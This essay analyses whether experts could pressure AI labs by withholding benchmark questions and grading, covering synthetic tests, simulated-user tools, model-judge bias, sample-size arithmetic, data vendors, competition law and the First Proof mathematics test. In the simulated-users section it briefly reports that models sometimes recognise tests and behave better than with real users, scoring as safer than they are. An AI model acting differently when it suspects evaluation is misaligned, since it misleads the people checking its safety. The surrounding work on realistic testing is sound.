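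The researchers tested the software by recreating seven subjects from MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, using a few Wikipedia pages for each. This cost less than $15 in total and took under five minutes per subject. When they averaged each model's scores across the subjects, the synthetic test ranked the models in the same order as MMLU. The new questions were also harder than the originals.

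The match was much worse within individual subjects. Across 56 pairs of scores, each for one model on one subject, the correlation between the synthetic test and MMLU was 0.38, so one set of scores explained only about 15% of the variation in the other. The perfect ranking also rests on only seven data points, from models of very different sizes, which are easier to rank than frontier models of similar ability.

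This result is fairly encouraging for specialists. If anatomists withheld their questions, a lab could use documents to estimate a model's general ability well, but its knowledge of anatomy much less accurately.

Synthetic tests can also contain flawed questions. Human reviewers checked 2,000 questions that the software had produced from recent documents and judged about 85% clear and answerable. If a 1,000-question test has 150 flawed questions, a model that answers 98% of the sound ones correctly makes 17 real mistakes, but the flawed questions could add as many as 150 false ones. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so labs have a greater need for someone to remove the flawed questions.

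*YourBench* predicts that people will move from writing questions to checking them. It leaves open whether this would improve the work or just replace many low-paid workers with a few skilled ones. With fewer workers, a smaller strike could stop a test, but the lab would also have fewer people to persuade to return.

Source documents also limit which questions a synthetic test can include. A lab can use a hospital's guideline to write a question about the recommended dose, but not one about what to do when a patient's history contradicts the guideline and nobody has written down the answer.

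### Simulated users

Tests of behavior often need a conversation, and a model can play the other person. Anthropic released two tools for this in 2025. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation, such as an employee asking an AI assistant to hide an accounting error. One model plays the employee and invents the emails and files, the model being tested responds, and a judge scores the transcript. Bloom starts from a behavior, such as flattery, and generates many situations that might bring it out.

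These tools threaten the leverage gained by withholding evaluation data more directly than synthetic exams do, because they test the behavior that strikers would want to influence. A few of the lab's staff can produce hundreds of conversations in a day without an outside supplier.

When Anthropic compared Bloom's scores with human scores on 40 transcripts, the best judge had a rank correlation of 0.86. That is good agreement on scoring, but it doesn't show that the simulated employees behave like real ones or that the scenarios cover what real users do.

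Models sometimes recognise that a situation is artificial and may then behave better than they would with a real user, which makes them score as safer than they are. Human-written tests can have the same problem, so this is an argument for realistic tests more than for human authors. Anthropic updated Petri in 2026 partly to make its scenes harder to recognise as tests.

### Replaying customers' conversations

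Labs already have a large supply of realistic conversations from their customers. To test a new model, a lab can take an old conversation, remove identifying details, and have the new model answer the last message. The request is real, so the model is less likely to treat it as a test. This method could also cover occupations that public benchmarks neglect. Mercor found barely any test questions for court clerks, but if clerks use a lab's chatbot, the lab has a record of what they ask.

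Customers also supply evaluation data, and they could withhold their conversations by opting out or leaving. Such a strike would have to be enormous to have much effect. Suppose a lab has a million usable conversations and wants to know how often its new model gives a harmful reply. If the rate is 1%, the lab can measure it to within about 0.02 percentage points using the full set. If a random 90% of customers opt out, the lab can still measure it to within 0.06 points using the remaining 100,000 conversations.

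A mass refusal would do more to hide rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 500,000 conversations, a sample of a million conversations has an 86% chance of including at least one case, while a sample of 100,000 has an 18% chance. The people who opt out may also differ from those who stay. If most doctors opted out together, the lab would know much less about medical use than you would expect from the overall numbers.

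Replaying conversations has other limits. Everything a user wrote after the first reply was a reaction to the old model, so a replay realistically tests only the new model's next reply. Privacy law and contracts with business customers can prevent a lab from using some of the most valuable conversations. Users also rarely supply a correct answer, so a lab that replays a patient's question about chest pain still needs a person or an automated grader to judge the new reply.

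### What goes wrong with model judges

A model judge can grade thousands of answers in the time a professional takes to grade a few. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), model judges became common because human grading was slow and expensive, and because human graders disagreed, which made results hard to reproduce. Developers now use model judges to compare models, filter synthetic data and provide feedback during training. Some newer judges work through explicit checks before scoring an answer, instead of scoring it after a single reading.

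Models used as judges make systematic mistakes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reviews research showing that models rate their own answers more favourably than other models' answers, and favour long answers and lists regardless of quality. The order in which a judge sees two answers can also affect its choice.

Correcting these biases one at a time can backfire. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined a correction for judges' preference for longer text. In a collection of news summaries, people also scored longer summaries higher (the correlation between length and quality was 0.79), so removing the influence of length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. A lab can't tell whether a judge's preference is a bias without knowing what people prefer.

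Even an accurate judge can rank models backwards. Suppose a judge answers 100 true-or-false questions, gets 80 right, and its answers become the answer key. Model A gets 85 right and Model B gets 95 right, and both are right whenever the judge is. Graded against the judge's key, Model A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's errors, and Model B scores 85 because it shares only 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
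|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85 | 95 |
| Agrees with the judge where the judge is right | 80 | 80 |
| Agrees with the judge where the judge is wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Score from the judge | 95 | 85 |

Model B loses points because it corrects more of the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal happens whenever a judge answers yes-or-no questions and grades models that are strictly better than itself. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade the ten best models on MMLU. Llama was right 79% of the time, but the resulting ranking put the models badly out of order.

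High agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a judge ranks models correctly. If a judge agrees with experts on 85% of answers for every model, its score for any one model could be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could misrank two models almost 30 points apart, and leading models often differ by only two or three points.

A judge's errors matter less if they are the same for every model, because they cancel out in a comparison. Two versions of one lab's model may have similar styles and make similar mistakes, so a judge may be good enough to choose between them. A lab needs human graders more when it compares its model with a rival's, or when it has to report how often a model behaves safely.

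### How many human gradings a judge can save

Instead of choosing between people and a judge, a lab can use a few human gradings to correct many judge scores. Suppose a judge approves 80% of a new model's 100,000 answers to medical questions. Doctors grade 400 of the answers, chosen at random, and approve 70%. The judge approved 78% of those same 400, so it seems to be 8 points too generous:

Corrected score = judge's average on all answers + (doctors' average − judge's average on the 400)

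= 80% + (70% − 78%) = 72%

This removes the judge's bias on average, but a poor judge can add so much random error that the lab would do better to ignore it. The solution is to give the judge a weight, λ:

Estimate = doctors' average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the 400)

The judge approved a slightly smaller share of the 400 than of the whole set, which suggests that the doctors happened to get a slightly worse sample. The formula raises their 70% to allow for this. A weight of 1 gives 72% again, and a weight of 0 leaves the doctors' 70% unchanged. The best weight is higher when the judge's scores follow the doctors' more closely.

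If judge scores are free and unlimited, and the lab uses the best weight, the saving depends only on the correlation between the judge's scores and the doctors', written ρ:

Gradings needed with a judge = gradings needed without one × (1 − ρ²)

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the doctors' gradings that the judge can predict. Unlimited judge scores remove the uncertainty that comes from that share, but only more gradings from doctors can reduce the rest.

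| Correlation between judge and doctors | Gradings needed to match 400 without a judge |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 76 |

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better when randomly chosen answers are graded yes or no. A lab can't get below the number in the table without a better judge, no matter how many judge scores it collects.

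### Why a frontier model needs more human grading

A correlation of 0.9 would make most graders unnecessary, but a judge is unlikely to reach it when the model being tested is as good as the judge. The main result of Dorner and colleagues is that if a judge agrees with experts no more often than the model answers correctly, the squared correlation is at most 0.5. The judge can then save at most half the human gradings. (The result assumes that the judge is right at least half the time.)

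Suppose a strong model gives 100 answers, 10 of them bad. The three judges in this table each make 10 mistakes, so each one agrees with the experts 90% of the time.

| Judge | Bad answers caught | Good answers rejected | Squared correlation | Gradings needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 321 |
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 222 |

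The judge that approves everything has a high agreement rate but is useless. The strict judge does best because it catches every bad answer, but half the answers it rejects are good, and only an expert can tell which ones. For a model that scores b, the strict judge's squared correlation is (2b − 1) ÷ (2b), which rises toward 0.5 but never reaches it as the model approaches a perfect score.

As models improve and fail less often, a judge has to make fewer mistakes to remain useful. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on how much it can reduce the number of gradings needed rises from a factor of two to a factor of four, so 400 gradings could fall to 100. A lab could get such a judge for a weaker model by using a stronger one, but it has no stronger model to grade its best model.

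In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, leading models saved more than half the gradings only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On a test of chatbot answers with expert graders, GPT-4 never saved half. Using the judge's degree of confidence instead of a yes or no helped, but still didn't save more than half for the strongest models. Other studies that Dorner and colleagues review rarely found a gain equivalent to more than 50% extra human gradings. A 50% gain would reduce 400 human gradings to about 267.

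The theorem compares the judge with the model it grades, so it applies equally to a judge and a model from 2026, even though these experiments used models from 2024 and today's judges are much better. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When judging is much easier, a judge can save more.

The theorem helps show how large a graders' strike must be to affect a lab's results. In the best case it allows for the lab, 200 gradings and a judge give the same precision as 400 gradings, so half of the graders could strike without making the results less precise. If 90% went on strike, leaving 40 gradings and the judge, the margin of error on a score of 70% would grow from about 4.5 points to 10.

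If every human grader refused, the lab could not measure the AI judge's bias on its new model. It could use human grades of older models' answers, but a judge's bias can change greatly from one model to the next. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, shows how test-makers depend on the same graders returning. It found human grading the best way to assess open-ended answers, and the one AI judge it tried showed the usual biases. But it reports that adding newer models will become infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the researchers will lose access to the experts who did the grading.

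A lab with less demanding standards can accept the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing systems either treat a judge's scores as correct or adjust them by rules of thumb. The graders then have leverage only over labs that need to know how large the errors are, or whose customers and regulators need to know.

### Physicians' rubrics

Experts can make judging easier by writing down what a good answer should contain. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote marking criteria for 5,000 realistic health conversations. A reply might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose points for suggesting a dangerous dose. A model judge checks each reply against the criteria.

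Checking whether a reply mentions an ambulance is much easier than deciding what a person with chest pain should do. The factor-of-two limit may therefore not apply to a judge with good criteria, even if it has less medical knowledge than the model it grades.

Physicians have less bargaining power when they write rubrics than when they grade answers. A lab needs graders again for every new model, but it can apply a finished rubric to every later model without asking the physicians who wrote it. HealthBench is also public, so any lab can use it.

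The lab will still want new rubrics, because medical advice changes and models learn to satisfy the old criteria. A rubric also covers only the mistakes its author expected. A reply that recommends the ambulance but misreads the patient's medication list could get full marks unless someone wrote a criterion about the list.

People also have to check that the judge applies the criteria correctly. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues note that this is especially expensive for clinical text, where the checkers have to be experts, and study how to use fewer human gradings. OpenAI went back to physicians to review models' responses when it introduced a version of ChatGPT for clinicians.

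### Answers that a program can check

Programs can often check code and mathematics without a human or model judge. They check code by running it on prepared inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. For formal proofs, a program such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the previous ones. These checks cost little to run and don't favour any developer's models. A lab can also write as many new programming tasks as it likes, if the checks are correct.

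That condition is hard to meet. In *BenchBench*, programs scored about 78% of the answers, and a model judge had to score the rest. Zheng and colleagues still had two people audit about 150 of the questions for ambiguity and wrong answer keys. Programs can also check the wrong thing. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers had to find the faulty tests.

Mathematics has the strongest automatic checks, but even there experts can assess things the checks can't. Suppose a lab's model writes a computer-checked proof about a theory in physics. The proof checker can confirm that every step is valid given the definitions, but it can't determine whether those definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind, whether the result is important, or how much it owes to earlier human work.

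Refusing to review such a proof would give experts little power over the lab. The lab would already know that the steps were valid and could publish the proof without a review. A refusal would mainly delay public recognition, and the lab would need only a few willing, respected experts to gain it.

A hospital choosing a medical model can't check its answers automatically, as a proof checker does for mathematics, and waiting to see what happens to patients is slow and dangerous. Legal advice is also hard to check, because a case may take years to resolve and a good argument can lose. In these fields, even a very capable AI judge needs people to confirm that its standards match the profession's. A lab that can't get enough people to do this could still try to buy gradings from experts elsewhere.

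### Switching to another test

A lab that can't reproduce a withheld test might not need to, because it can choose a different one. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model.

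For 36 of the benchmarks, a developer reported its own model's score on a test it had wholly or partly created. More than half of these came out in 2025, so the practice seems to be growing. OpenAI alone promoted 10 benchmarks of its own.

Losing one test would rarely stop a developer from advertising a model. If accountants withdrew a tax benchmark, the developer could report results on finance, spreadsheets or general reasoning instead. Few readers would notice the missing score, since they are used to seeing a different selection with each new model.

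Labs would find it harder to drop the most popular benchmarks unnoticed, because readers expect to see them. But the suppliers of these benchmarks have little left to withhold. AIME 2025, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, consists of public questions from an American school mathematics competition, and 2,500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are already public.

Developers also keep using popular tests after experts find fault with them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the announcements citing the exam came after that report. Developers that use a flawed test written by experts will probably also accept a flawed synthetic one, at least for advertising.

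Labs have this freedom to switch mainly in their marketing. A regulator can require a particular test, a hospital can refuse to buy a model without one, and a lab's engineers can't fix a weakness in tax advice by measuring something else. The study left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers usually report safety results. None of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements tested safety or bias, so withholding a safety test would not have changed the announcements.

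## Could enough suppliers hold out together?

A lab that can't find a good enough synthetic test or another benchmark needs people to write questions and grade answers, but it doesn't need most of a profession. Whether a strike succeeds depends on how many experts the lab needs and how many keep refusing when it offers more money.

### How few questions a lab needs

Suppose a lab wants to know what share of all possible cardiology questions its model would answer correctly. It tests the model on a random sample and allows for a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for this margin, which also shows how many questions a given margin requires:

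Questions needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the model's score, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. A score of 50% takes the most questions to measure. The lab needs 385 questions to estimate it to within 5 percentage points and 2,401 to within 2.

If each expert writes ten questions, 39 experts are enough to measure the score to within 5 points. That is 0.4% of a profession of 10,000 people. Even if 99% of the profession joined a strike, it would fail, because the remaining 100 people could write 1,000 questions, enough to measure the score to within about 3 points.

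The lab needs even fewer experts if it asks the model each question several times. Models often get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and averaging the attempts reduces this source of error. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance. About 130 questions would then give the same precision as 385, and 13 experts could write them.

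On the other hand, ten questions from one cardiologist may resemble each other, so the lab learns less from them than from ten questions by different people. Miller measured this effect on MGSM, a test with 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the similarity between translations made the margin of error 1.88 times as large. If an expert's ten questions were as alike as ten translations of one problem, the lab would need about 136 experts instead of 39, but 136 is still only 1.4% of the profession.

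### Evidence from shortened benchmarks

Researchers have tested how well a small part of a benchmark can replace the whole, usually to save computation. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) kept random samples of questions from 70 benchmarks and measured how far models' scores moved from their scores on the full versions. Dropping the other questions roughly simulates a strike by randomly chosen question writers.

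| Share of questions withheld | Average error, text benchmarks | Average error, agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 80% | 2.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 90% | 3.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 98% | 7.4 points | 13.3 points |

Agent benchmarks, in which models carry out tasks by themselves, lose more accuracy when tasks are withheld, probably because many of them are small. A strike against these benchmarks is more promising because they have fewer tasks to spare and each task takes an expert longer to write.

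Most random samples in the study gave small errors, but a few gave much larger ones. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so an unlucky sample is too easy or too hard for all of them, and testing more models doesn't correct the error. This error would matter most to a lab that has to prove its model passes a fixed threshold, and less to a lab comparing two models, because it would move both scores in the same direction.

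Choosing questions carefully can work better than sampling at random. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated models' scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from only 100 of them, with an average error under 2 points. They used earlier models' answers to find questions that could each stand in for many others. During a graders' strike, a lab could use the same idea to decide which few answers its remaining graders should mark.

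However, this method needs results from a fair number of earlier models on the full test, so it can't help with a test that strikers prevented anyone from building. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that their way of choosing questions usually predicted scores more accurately than existing methods, but performed poorly with results from very few models.

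A lab may be able to estimate a missing score without new questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained most of the differences. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. For a score near 50%, that is about as accurate as a new test with 50 questions.

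The prediction only works for a benchmark on which several other models have already been tested, so it wouldn't help a lab in a field without such results. It also doesn't show the lab which questions its model gets wrong. And a safety benchmark was among the five least tied to general ability, which suggests labs would have more trouble predicting a withheld safety score than a withheld coding score.

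### When a strike could work

A lab needs many more experts if it wants more detailed results. To score each of 50 subfields of medicine separately to within 5 points, it needs 19,250 questions, or 1,925 experts writing ten each. A strike would start to reduce the lab's accuracy once about 81% of the profession refused. If the lab also had to replace every question each quarter, and nobody would write more than ten a year, a strike by 23% would be enough.

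| What the lab needs | Questions per year | Experts needed, at ten questions each | Share of 10,000 experts who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, to within 5 points | 385 | 39 | 99.6% |
| One score, to within 2 points | 2,401 | 241 | 97.6% |
| 50 separate scores, to within 5 points | 19,250 | 1,925 | 81% |
| 50 separate scores, replaced quarterly | 77,000 | 7,700 | 23% |

The last row depends heavily on the limit of ten questions per expert each year. If the lab paid experts to write forty each, it would again need only 1,925 of them. Replacing questions frequently means more work, but the lab needs more people only if the willing experts have no time to write more.

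Strikers also don't have to organise the whole profession. If 200 people work in each subfield, 162 of them could spoil that subfield's score.

It isn't clear that labs want scores for each subfield. In Mercor's map, public benchmarks cover only 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs. An occupation can count as covered with only five test prompts, and a score based on so few could be off by more than 40 points. Labs may have better private tests, but they already sell models for work that no public test covers. A strike over subfield scores would work only if a regulator or a large buyer, such as a hospital chain, insisted on having them.

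If only 20 people in the world can write good questions on a subject, and each writes ten, the lab can measure its model to within 7 points at best. If half of them refuse, the margin of error grows to 10 points, and if 15 refuse, it grows to 14. Even a small strike can therefore make the measurement significantly less precise, but the lab still learns something as long as anyone keeps writing questions.

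A lab may also want a professional body's name on its results. If a hospital will buy only a model that the national college of cardiologists has endorsed, individual cardiologists cannot replace that endorsement, however many the lab recruits. This kind of refusal is probably the easiest to organise, because the college's board can refuse with a single vote and its members lose little or no income. However, it gives the college leverage only if buyers care about its endorsement in particular. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians directly for HealthBench, and many buyers may find that reassuring enough.

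### The supply market in 2026

Labs can look for replacement experts in Mercor's network, which Foody says has more than five million people. Many of them seem to get very little work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In the first half of 2026, that was about $410 million of $614 million in revenue, or about $80 per person in the network. At $100 an hour, that would be less than an hour's work each in six months.

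The average combines people who work full time with people who only signed up. But it suggests that a vendor facing a strike could contact many people who want more work than they get. Most of them won't have a given specialty, so they could replace striking general office workers more easily than striking pediatric heart surgeons.

Labs can also choose among vendors. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 companies for this work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them. A vendor can depend on a single client for 14% to 48% of its revenue, while that client can move its work elsewhere.

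A lab can change suppliers quickly. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, Google soon said it would leave, reportedly taking about 20% of Scale's revenue with it. In that case, Google wanted to keep its plans from a competitor, and no group of workers was involved. Google also dropped the vendor Appen a year after Appen's raters won a pay rise.

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta, a major client, because of a security breach, yet its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. That growth came mostly from other labs. A vendor could survive offending one of its clients, but it could hardly support a strike against all of them.

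Mercor expects this dependence to fall, with makers of foundation models providing less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from about 91% in early 2026. It also plans to open an office in Asia and sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. More buyers would give experts more places to work during a strike against one lab, but would help much less if the experts objected to how all the labs' models behave.

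### Why people break strikes

Even experts who want a strike to succeed have a reason to let others strike for them, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a cardiologist could earn $4,000 by writing ten questions, and would value a safer medical model at $50,000. Joining the strike makes financial sense for her only if her refusal raises its chance of success by at least 8 percentage points. In a profession of 10,000, one person's refusal hardly changes the odds, and if the strike succeeds, she gets the safer model whether she joined or not.

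The temptation to break the strike grows as more people join it. If only 10% of the profession refuses, the lab can choose from the other 9,000 people and has no reason to pay more than usual, but if nearly everyone refuses, the few who are willing become very valuable. In the earlier example, a lab with only a poor replacement would have given up as much as $8 million for the cardiologists' data. If 39 cardiologists, or one in 256, could write a test of the same value, the lab could offer each of them up to about $205,000 for ten questions, and the strike would fail if they accepted.

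Smaller strikes face less of this pressure, but they may be too small to win much. If the $8 million were spread evenly over 50 subfields, the lab would pay at most $160,000 for the data on any one of them. Divided among 39 experts, that is about $4,100 each, barely more than their normal pay. But the strikers also couldn't win a change in the model that cost the lab more than $160,000.

Organisers can reduce free-riding by collecting pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed, so nobody gives up pay for a strike that never starts. A donor could also replace the lost income of everyone in a 200-person subfield for $800,000. Neither method stops someone from accepting a much larger offer later, but people who refuse because they think a model is dangerous are probably less likely to accept one than people who want a raise.

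Concern for reputation can also keep specialists from breaking a strike, since they often know each other and depend on each other for referrals and jobs. But strike-breaking is easy to hide in evaluation work, because an expert can do the work alone at home under a contract that forbids both sides to discuss it.

### Who owns the work

Any freelancer can refuse a task, but experts often don't own the material they would like to withhold. Under US copyright law, an employer owns what its employees write as part of their jobs. So a hospital can license its cardiologists' written case reviews to an AI lab over their objections, if privacy law allows it.

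Freelancers usually own their work until they sign it away. But the US Copyright Act lets a buyer and a freelancer agree in writing that the buyer will be the legal author of nine kinds of commissioned work, including tests and answer material for tests. An expert who signs such an agreement can withhold only future work.

Confidentiality terms can stop experts from giving finished questions to a rival lab or telling colleagues what a lab has asked for, though they don't force anyone to accept new tasks. Some contracts also limit what workers can do together. Silva cites a 2024 investigation of a platform used by Google that required workers to give up their right to collective legal action.

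### When employees strike

US labour law protects employees who strike over pay or working conditions, although the employer can hire permanent replacements. This protection generally doesn't cover employees who refuse part of their job while being paid for the rest. A hospital could discipline cardiologists who kept treating patients but refused to grade a model's answers, if grading was part of their job.

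The demand also has to concern the strikers' interests as employees. Nurses who have to act on a model's advice could argue that its honesty affects their working conditions. Employees who want the model to treat strangers better would have a weaker case.

### When independent professionals refuse together

Competition law treats independent professionals as separate businesses, so an agreement between them to stop supplying a customer can be illegal. The main US precedent, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), concerned lawyers whom the city of Washington, D.C., paid $20 to $30 an hour to defend people too poor to hire their own. In 1983, about 90 of the roughly 100 lawyers who did most of this work refused new cases until the city raised the fees. The city gave in within about two weeks.

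More than 1,200 lawyers had registered for this work, and fewer than a tenth of them defeated the city. Few of the other 1,100 stepped in, even though the courts needed lawyers every day. This is encouraging for strikers facing a large reserve of registered experts, because people on a list don't necessarily turn up. But an AI lab can usually wait longer than a criminal court.

Lawyers who represented poor defendants won higher pay by striking, but the Supreme Court ruled that they had illegally fixed prices. They had argued that better pay would give their clients a better defence. The Court ruled against them without requiring proof that they had power over the market. Freelance experts who jointly refused to evaluate models until a lab raised its rates would run the same risk.

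In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to free speech protected the peaceful parts of a boycott because the boycotters sought political and social change. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had boycotted white-owned shops from 1966 to demand desegregation, the hiring of Black police officers and other changes, and the shop owners had sued for their losses.

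A demand about a model's values falls somewhere between the two cases. Suppose cardiologists ask for no money but refuse to write tests until a lab stops its model from reassuring people with dangerous symptoms. Their purpose resembles that of the Mississippi boycott, but they are competing sellers, like the Washington lawyers, whereas the boycotters were mostly customers.

A less famous case is closer to withholding evaluation data. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of fewer than 100 dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who used them to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would make bad decisions and harm patients, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. The dentists had withheld information that a customer wanted for judging quality and cost, which is roughly what striking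 evaluators would do.

The dentists also had money at stake, because insurers could use the X-rays to refuse payment. A court would probably ask whether striking cardiologists stood to gain as well. If they demanded that the model stop giving medical advice, they would be protecting their own business from a competitor. A demand that the model give honest advice would look less self-interested. If they also demanded higher fees, the strike would be much closer to the Washington case. None of the three rulings settles how a court would treat a strike purely over values.

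Experts who want pay may have gained some legal protection since then. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could refuse to race until they got better pay, even if they were independent contractors, because the dispute was over pay for their labour. By that reasoning, people who sell hours of grading have a better case than people who sell finished tests. But the ruling binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and part of New England, and a dispute about a model's values may not count as a labour dispute.

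The European Union is more permissive about pay. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow self-employed people who work alone to bargain together over working conditions if their position is similar to that of employees. This group includes people who earn at least half of their work income from one client and people who work through digital labour platforms, so the guidelines may cover many data vendors' experts.

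The Commission also said it wouldn't act against other solo workers who bargain with a company that has at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million, which includes any frontier lab. It accepts a joint refusal to work only where necessary and proportionate for reaching an agreement. The guidelines cover matters such as pay, hours and safety at work, so a demand about how a chatbot treats its users would be hard to include.

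*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* recommends that the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice issue "safe harbor" rules listing the kinds of joint bargaining that are allowed. It adds that states may also be able to help, because federal competition law exempts some arrangements that a state authorises and supervises. Rules that covered only payment would protect experts who bargained together for higher fees, but leave those who bargained for a safer model at legal risk.

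## What happened when groups set terms for evaluation data?

In 2026 a group of mathematicians wrote a test for AI models and let labs enter only on the group's terms. Of the real cases, their project, First Proof, comes closest to using evaluation data as leverage, because the group controlled unpublished problems that labs wanted to be seen solving. Others who have tried to set terms include the contributors to FrontierMath, a non-profit that certifies scores, contractors who grade models for Google and Meta, and a Māori broadcaster. Several of them won better testing, disclosure or pay, but none got a lab to promise a change in how its model behaves.

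### First Proof's trial round

First Proof began in February 2026 as an experiment by eleven mathematicians. It had no funding or formal grading, according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. The team took ten lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem, from its members' unreleased papers. They posted the problems online for anyone to try and held back their own proofs for a week.

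OpenAI and Google both posted answers to all ten problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes five of OpenAI's proofs as apparently correct, along with six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics. Experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's six. Together, the two labs solved as many as eight problems. The best public models had solved only two when the team tried them beforehand, and outsiders who had several models check each other's work solved one more.

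The mathematicians couldn't tell why the labs did so much better. The labs may have used stronger unreleased models or better software around them, or their staff may have helped. The mathematicians had asked for proofs without human mathematical input but hadn't enforced this. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's statement that it ran its model "with limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. Google said nobody had intervened in its run, but outsiders had no way to check. Keeping the proofs secret stopped the models from copying them, but it gave the mathematicians no control over how the labs produced their answers.

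### Conditions for the second round

The team wanted to be able to verify the next results, so it set up a non-profit foundation, gathered ten new problems and announced a second round on 14 March. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, list what an entrant had to accept:

- The system could use only AI models that any member of the public could access by 28 May.
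- It had to answer all ten problems within 24 hours, with no human help after the start.
- It had to perform about as well as the best public models.
- First Proof would run the system itself, and publish the answers, logs and code on 10 June.

Each system ran on a fresh server in First Proof's own cloud account, so a lab's staff couldn't guide the model during the run. Thirty mathematicians then graded 39 solutions, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. The solutions carried random animal names instead of their developers' names. If all thirty graders worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of an expert's time, and First Proof needs that labour again in every round.

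The people who wrote the problems had to accept conditions too. They could discuss a problem with an AI system only if its provider stored nothing from the conversation, and they had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026.

That promise is a small version of experts jointly refusing to work for labs. But the 17 named contributors attached no demand to it, and it works more like a conflict-of-interest rule than a strike. Plenty of other mathematicians were also willing to help. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that when the team behind one academic entry asked colleagues for practice problems to tune its system, it received 30 within days, three times as many as the test contained.

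The rule about stored conversations made it harder to choose good problems. Before the test, the authors tried their problems on several public models and dropped one that a model quickly reduced to a known result. They couldn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI later entered, because it wasn't available without data storage. The organisers therefore had to pick ten problems without knowing whether that model could already solve them.

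### Which labs stayed away?

Four systems took part in the second round. OpenAI, the only large company to take part, entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams entered three harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and check their answers. One came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one from the University of California, Los Angeles, and one from Princeton.

It is unclear whether the other labs refused the conditions. The rule on public models excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Anthropic hadn't released. But the two companies could apparently have entered their public models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which the academic teams used in their harnesses.

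Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and the three academic groups agreed to the protocols, which suggests that others had the chance, but it doesn't describe any lab turning them down. Abouzaid and colleagues write only that they invited companies and academic teams and chose the entrants after discussions with those who were interested. Anthropic's absence in June is poor evidence of a boycott, because the company had donated money to the project and entered a system in the next round on much the same terms.

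### How much did OpenAI give up?

OpenAI gave up very little by agreeing. The public could already use ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and running it on all ten problems cost $117. OpenAI supplied a prompt and let First Proof publish the results. It could hardly have prevented a similar test, since two of the academic teams built their harnesses mainly on the same model. A lab that accepts a condition this easy to meet might still reject one that would lose it customers or take engineering time.

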